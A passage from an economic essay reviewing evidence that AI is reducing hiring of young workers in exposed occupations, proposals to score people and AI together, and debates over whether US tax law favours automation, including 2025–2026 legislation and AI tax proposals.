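The most detailed evidence on employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

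They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in these firms grew about 6 percent after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 0.89/1.10, or 81 percent, of what it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap of 19 percent is up from 15 percent in July 2025, and older workers show nothing like it. Firms have been hiring fewer young people rather than pushing them out faster, and base pay has hardly changed.

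To separate automation from augmentation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the AI company Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the model's help. Where the share of automating conversations was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among young workers was about 10 percentage points lower. The share of augmenting conversations had no clear association with young workers' employment growth, but among workers in their forties a higher share went with growth about 2 points faster.

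This is the best evidence so far that Brynjolfsson's distinction matters for jobs. However, the classification describes what happens to a task, and the same task may matter to several people. Suppose a senior programmer hands Claude work that a junior would once have done. The conversation counts as automation, but the senior gets more done and the firm doesn't hire the junior. The results fit Brynjolfsson's claim no better than they fit Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's claim about whose tasks the machine takes.

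These findings also seem to conflict with the call-centre study, in which novices gained the most, because customer support is one of the occupations where young workers' employment has fallen. But a tool can make every novice better at the job and still lead the firm to employ fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, and complements the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. But the call-centre assistant learned some of that tacit knowledge from top agents' chats, so experience may not protect workers for long.

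Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that none of this establishes that AI caused the gap. Education is the biggest complication, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Adjusting for this shrinks the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. The adjustment may remove the effect of a separate problem, such as the pandemic's damage to schooling, but it may also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at much of what colleges teach.

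Timing is another difficulty. Relative to other occupations, young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and was already falling back before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 it had returned to roughly its earlier level, and it has since dropped about 17 points below that.

The pattern is also much weaker outside ADP's payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment growth was lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 13 percentage points in ADP's data but only 2 in the government's large American Community Survey. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, so the effect may be real in office work and much smaller across the whole economy.

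Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked instead at unemployment and found no significant rise among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. Both findings could be right, because a graduate who hoped to write software but now waits tables counts as employed.

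If firms do adjust mainly by not hiring, the usual forms of bargaining power are little help. People who were never hired can't threaten to quit, and the workers who could strike on their behalf are those whose own jobs and pay have held up so far.

### Scoring people and AI together

Brynjolfsson told Korinek that engineers are extremely good at hitting whatever target they are given, and that most targets in AI reward imitation. He hoped to publish measures of augmentation within a year or so. Centaur evaluations, which he and Haupt proposed in 2025, are an attempt at such a measure. They score a person and an AI together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson observe that developers usually test AI without a human, which rewards systems that don't need one. A joint test can also show whether people understand the system and find it helpful, which is hard to learn by testing the AI alone.

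A joint score helps a firm judge how a tool will perform in practice, but it is a weaker guide to workers' bargaining power, which depends on how much worse the AI would do alone. If a person and an AI score 95 together and the AI scores 94 alone, the person has almost no bargaining power. A developer could also raise the joint score just by making the AI better at working alone.

Adding a person does not always improve on the AI's performance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, by Vaccaro and others, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. A centaur evaluation, which tests people and AI together, would serve Brynjolfsson's purpose better if it also tested the AI alone and rewarded developers for increasing the team's lead over it.

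## Two firms with equal profits: would neutral taxes reduce automation?

The essay's case for tax reform starts with two businesses that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both owe corporate tax, but only the first has wages to tax, so Brynjolfsson concludes that the second pays "far less in total taxes".

He doesn't state the wages. Suppose each worker earns $100,000 and is single without children. At 2026 federal rates, the bill looks like this:

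| | A thousand workers | No workers |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax at 21 percent | $210 million | $210 million |
| Payroll tax at 15.3 percent | $15.3 million | 0 |
| Income tax, about $13,000 per worker | $13 million | 0 |
| Total | $238.3 million | $210 million |

The second firm pays 12 percent less tax, which is hardly "far less". It would pay half as much only if the first firm's workers each paid $210,000 a year in tax. The gap is small because a profit of $1 million per worker is unusually high. If the first firm had ten thousand workers and the same profit, the second would pay less than half as much.

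The gap is also larger if the corporate tax rate is low. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) gives effective tax rates (the share of profit taken after deductions and allowances) of 7.9 percent for Alphabet and 3.6 percent for Meta. If both imaginary firms paid Meta's rate, the second would pay 44 percent less than the first.

However, the first firm also generates more income, because it pays wages on top of the same profit. The government collects 21.5 percent of the firm's combined profit and labour costs, which total about $1.11 billion, compared with 21 percent for the second firm. The second firm therefore yields less tax revenue mostly because it generates less income, and the government recovers that revenue if the thousand people find similar jobs elsewhere. If they don't, the loss could be serious, since about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour.

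### Why a firm might choose the machine

Lost revenue is a problem for the government, but it doesn't give a firm a reason to automate. The owners of each firm keep $790 million after corporate tax, so they have no reason to prefer one business to the other. Taxes on labour encourage automation only if they raise what a firm pays for a worker.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Before tax, a worker costs 75 and a machine that does the same job costs 80, so without taxes the firm hires the worker. Suppose tax takes 30 percent of the firm's spending on labour and 5 percent of its spending on the machine. The worker then costs 75/0.70, or about 107, and the machine costs 80/0.95, or about 84, so the firm buys the machine. If tax takes 20 percent of both, the worker costs about 94 and the machine 100, so the firm hires the worker.

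Taxes are neutral if they don't change whether the firm hires the worker or buys the machine. Equal rates are neutral in the example, but real taxes on capital usually apply to an investment's return, not its whole cost. Suppose 60 of the machine's cost of 80 covers wear and 20 is the return its investors require. A 20 percent tax on the return raises the machine's cost only to 60 + 20/0.80 = 85. The worker still costs 94, so the firm buys the machine. It would hire the worker only if the tax rate on labour fell below about 12 percent.

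The example also assumes that the worker insists on taking home 75. Hemel notes in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* that, in economists' standard view, workers bear the whole US payroll tax through lower pay. If so, the tax reduces workers' income without raising what the firm pays to employ them, and it gives the firm no incentive to choose the machine.

Brynjolfsson supports his claim of a bias by comparing top tax rates, which in 2021 were 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. This comparison leaves out corporate tax. On $100 of profit, a company pays $21 in corporate tax, and a 20 percent tax on the remaining $79 takes another $15.80, for a total of 36.8 percent, which is nearly equal to the top rate on wages. His better evidence is that shareholders can put off tax until they sell, and that their heirs can escape tax on the gain altogether.

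### Equal rates, optimal rates and an automation tax

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), the essay's main source on taxes, measures these advantages more carefully. It estimates that the effective tax rate on labour was 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent after counting the benefits people lose when they take a job. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. About half of the fall before 2017 came from rules that let firms write off purchases sooner.

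They then calculated which rates would raise the same revenue at the lowest cost to welfare. The basic rule is to put lower taxes on whatever shrinks more when taxed. They assume that a 1 percent rise in the share of income that people keep after tax increases the supply of capital by 0.65 percent and of labour by 0.70 percent. With *t* as the tax rate, their formulas become:

- Capital: *t*/(1 − *t*) = *m*/0.65
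- Labour: *t*/(1 − *t*) = *m*/0.70 − 0.15(1 − *m*)

The number *m* rises with the government's need for revenue. A value of about 0.236 gives their optimal rates of 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labour. The 0.15 represents frictions in the labour market. People who lose a job typically take a lasting pay cut of 5 to 25 percent, which suggests that jobs are worth more to workers than their next best option and that the economy has too few jobs. Without the 0.15 term, the optimal rates would be nearly equal.

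The model compares the tax system of the 2010s with several alternatives:

| Policy | Labour tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labour share | Welfare, as consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rates | 18.22% | 26.65% | None | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points | +0.09% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.14% |

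An automation tax is an extra tax on capital only where it takes over tasks in which labour has a comparative advantage. With a tax of 10.15 percent, a firm automates such a task only if doing so cuts the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. The reasoning is that the last task a firm automates saves it almost nothing, because the machine and the worker cost nearly the same, yet the worker still loses a job. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so" automation. A machine that halves the cost of a task is not subject to the tax, and society is better off using it heavily, so the last row combines an automation tax with a lower tax on capital in general.

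Equal rates, optimal rates and an automation tax are therefore different policies. Equal rates are best only if capital and labour respond equally to tax and the labour market has no frictions. Optimal rates account for differences in response and for frictions, and once they are in place, an automation tax adds no benefit in the model. It helps only when politics or fear of capital flight prevents governments from changing the other rates.

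Optimal rates raise employment and welfare the most, but the automation tax raises the labour share more. Someone who worries about the concentration of income, as Brynjolfsson does, might reasonably prefer the automation tax even though it ranks lower in the model.

### Is the tax system really biased?

Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick, whose comments appeared with the paper, doubt that a tax office could run an automation tax. Katz points out that even some software displaces workers while other software makes them more productive. Firms would also relabel their purchases. Zwick notes that consultants already specialise in reclassifying parts of buildings as shorter-lived assets to get faster write-offs. Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought, but replied that optimal rates would make such a tax unnecessary.

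Zwick also questions the figure of 0.65 for capital and cites estimates of 6 to 14. With a value of 6, the optimal tax rate on capital falls to around 5 percent, close to the actual rate after 2017. Acemoglu answered that a single firm may find capital easily, but the total supply depends on household saving and responds much less. The finding of a bias still holds with a value of 1, but probably not with 6.

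Katz's other objection concerns workers' bargaining power, which may cause part of the friction in the model by letting them get more than the minimum they would accept. American workers have lost much of that power, so Katz thinks the friction has shrunk and the case for lighter taxes on labour has weakened. By this logic, the model would justify less help for workers as they fell further into the Turing Trap. Brynjolfsson wants to preserve their bargaining power partly for political reasons, which the model leaves out.

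The economist Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the paper had no direct evidence that relative taxes change how much firms automate. Studies of faster tax write-offs, which Zwick summarises, found that investment rose and that employment rose or stayed the same. One study found that firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. The model also predicts that capital tax cuts create some jobs, so these findings don't contradict it. But in the model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost about $163,000 per job, compared with $46,000 for a labour tax cut that lost the same revenue.

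Hemel, a legal scholar, objects that whether a tax system is biased for or against capital depends on what it is compared with. Suppose Lisa earns 10, saves it and gets a 10 percent return. A 40 percent income tax, on both wages and returns, leaves her 6.36 to spend later. A 40 percent consumption tax leaves her 6.60. A tax of 40 percent on wages and 20 percent on returns leaves her 6.48, so it favours capital compared with the income tax and penalises it compared with the consumption tax. The US system is a similar hybrid. Brynjolfsson's simple comparison of rates is open to this objection, while Acemoglu and colleagues avoid it by comparing actual rates with calculated optimal ones.

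Hemel also doubts that a robot is just capital. A tavern that replaces its bartenders with robots is partly paying the engineers who designed them, and engineers usually pay higher tax rates than bartenders, so tax revenue might even rise. This argument holds if the engineers are paid in wages. Hemel makes an exception for founders, who take most of their gains as shares. That exception matters more for software, because a company can sell a finished system to thousands of taverns without hiring many more engineers.

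The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, defends immediate write-offs as neutral. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson points out that firms already deduct wages when they pay them. If a firm can also deduct a machine at once, a 21 percent corporate tax reduces the cost of a worker from 75 to 59 and the cost of a machine from 80 to 63, so the worker remains cheaper.

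This is right about corporate tax. But wages are also subject to payroll and personal income taxes, and a firm that borrows to buy a machine can deduct both the interest and the machine's price. Together, these deductions can make the effective tax on the machine negative.

Watson also cites the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that by 2018 labour was taxed only slightly more heavily than capital on average. But that average includes taxes on profits from past investments, while a firm choosing between a worker and a machine cares about the tax on one more machine. By Watson's own account, immediate write-offs reduce that tax to zero for an investment that only breaks even.

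Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd concluded in the 1980s that capital should go untaxed in the long run. Brynjolfsson acknowledges in an endnote that favouring wages would reverse that conclusion. The intuition is that a tax on returns compounds. If savings earn 5 percent a year and tax takes a fifth of that, a saver loses about 1 percent of what the money would have bought after one year, but 38 percent after fifty.

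The result assumes that the supply of capital responds without limit to its return. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning revised the result in 2020. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that if the response is limited, the government in the model builds up so many assets that it can eventually tax neither capital nor labour, which does not support taxing machines lightly and workers heavily.

### The 2025 law and the proposals of 2026

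Congress has since made the advantages for capital more durable. The 2017 law allowed full write-offs for equipment only for a limited period. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of eligible property in the first year if they acquired it after January 19, 2025, according to guidance from the US tax authority, the IRS (2026). The 2025 law also relaxed the limit on deducting business interest, according to Leddy of Checkpoint News.

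It treats research similarly. For tax years beginning after 2024, firms can deduct domestic research costs immediately, and the change is permanent, according to Grant Thornton's *Full expensing of domestic research permanent under OBBBA*. This largely reverses a rule, in effect since 2022, that made firms spread the deduction over several years, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). Much research spending goes to pay, so the change also favours labour, though mainly workers who might develop automation technology.

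By 2026, politicians were proposing to tax AI itself. In August, the Democratic representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and spend the money on work such as construction and child care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" to address job losses, funded by taxes on technology companies (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take a 50 percent share in leading AI companies (Bramwell, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

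A token tax would fall on an AI assistant that helps a call-centre agent as well as on a chatbot that replaces one, so it is not an automation tax in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense. Ramzanali's 34 options also include a robot tax, a tax on layoffs and a surcharge for displaced workers. Hemel had already criticised this kind of layoff tax because it would penalise a tavern that replaces a bartender but spare a new competitor that never hired one. The tax would also miss firms that simply hire fewer young people.

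### Wage subsidies, value-added tax and training

Brynjolfsson suggests going beyond neutral taxes to favour wages, for instance with a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. When Hemel wrote, the credit gave a parent of two on very low pay 40 cents per extra dollar earned, well above the payroll tax on that dollar. The credit encourages people to work, and some of the benefit may reach employers through lower wages. But it doesn't make workers harder to replace, and someone whose job exists only because of a subsidy depends on the government almost as much as someone living on a basic income.

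A value-added tax, which Ramzanali lists but the essay doesn't propose, would fall on a firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms. It would tax the income from production whether that income went to workers or owners. At 10 percent, it would raise about $111 million from the firm with a thousand workers and $100 million from the firm with none, if neither bought new equipment. The tax would protect tax revenue as income moved to owners, but it would do little to discourage automation, because firms get back the tax they pay on new machines.

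Training could do more for bargaining power. Brynjolfsson estimates that a firm may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible human capital for each dollar it spends on machine learning. But a firm that trains a worker may lose her to a competitor. If training costs 10 and adds 15 to what she produces, and she has an even chance of leaving, the firm can expect at most 7.5 and won't pay for it. The worker may not be able to afford it herself. Brynjolfsson therefore wants the government to provide or subsidise training. Watson, who opposes higher taxes on capital, also wants firms to be able to deduct the cost of all kinds of training.

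The skills that firms are least willing to pay for give workers the most power, because workers who can take them to another employer can ask for more. This advantage lasts only until a machine learns the same skill, which the call-centre AI assistant did fairly quickly.

### Would the winners allow it?

Neutral taxes can save a job only while the worker and the machine cost about the same. If the price of the machine in the earlier example fell from 80 to 40, the firm would buy it even without taxes, and only a subsidy of more than 35 would keep the worker employed. The estimated gains are also small compared with the fall in labour's share of US private business income outside farming, from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017. Optimal taxes would recover about a ninth of that loss, and the automation tax a little over a quarter. Such measures would probably slow the loss of workers'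 power without stopping it, though they could allow time to build new political institutions.

Higher taxes on capital could weaken workers in one respect. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing labour has a financial reason to care whether people have jobs. If it depended on a few AI companies instead, it would have more reason to look after those companies. Public ownership of the kind Sanders proposes would help citizens only as long as they controlled the government.

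It is also unclear why the people who gain from automation would accept any of this, given how the winners from free trade treated their promise of compensation. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an automation tax for the case in which owners have enough influence to keep capital taxes low, but such owners could presumably block that tax too.

The public seems willing to tax AI. Ramzanali cites a campaign group's survey in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. That support may not be enough, since average Americans' views have had little influence on policy in the past. But if Congress passed a substantial tax on AI against the companies' wishes, that would be good evidence that their wealth had not yet given them control of policy.
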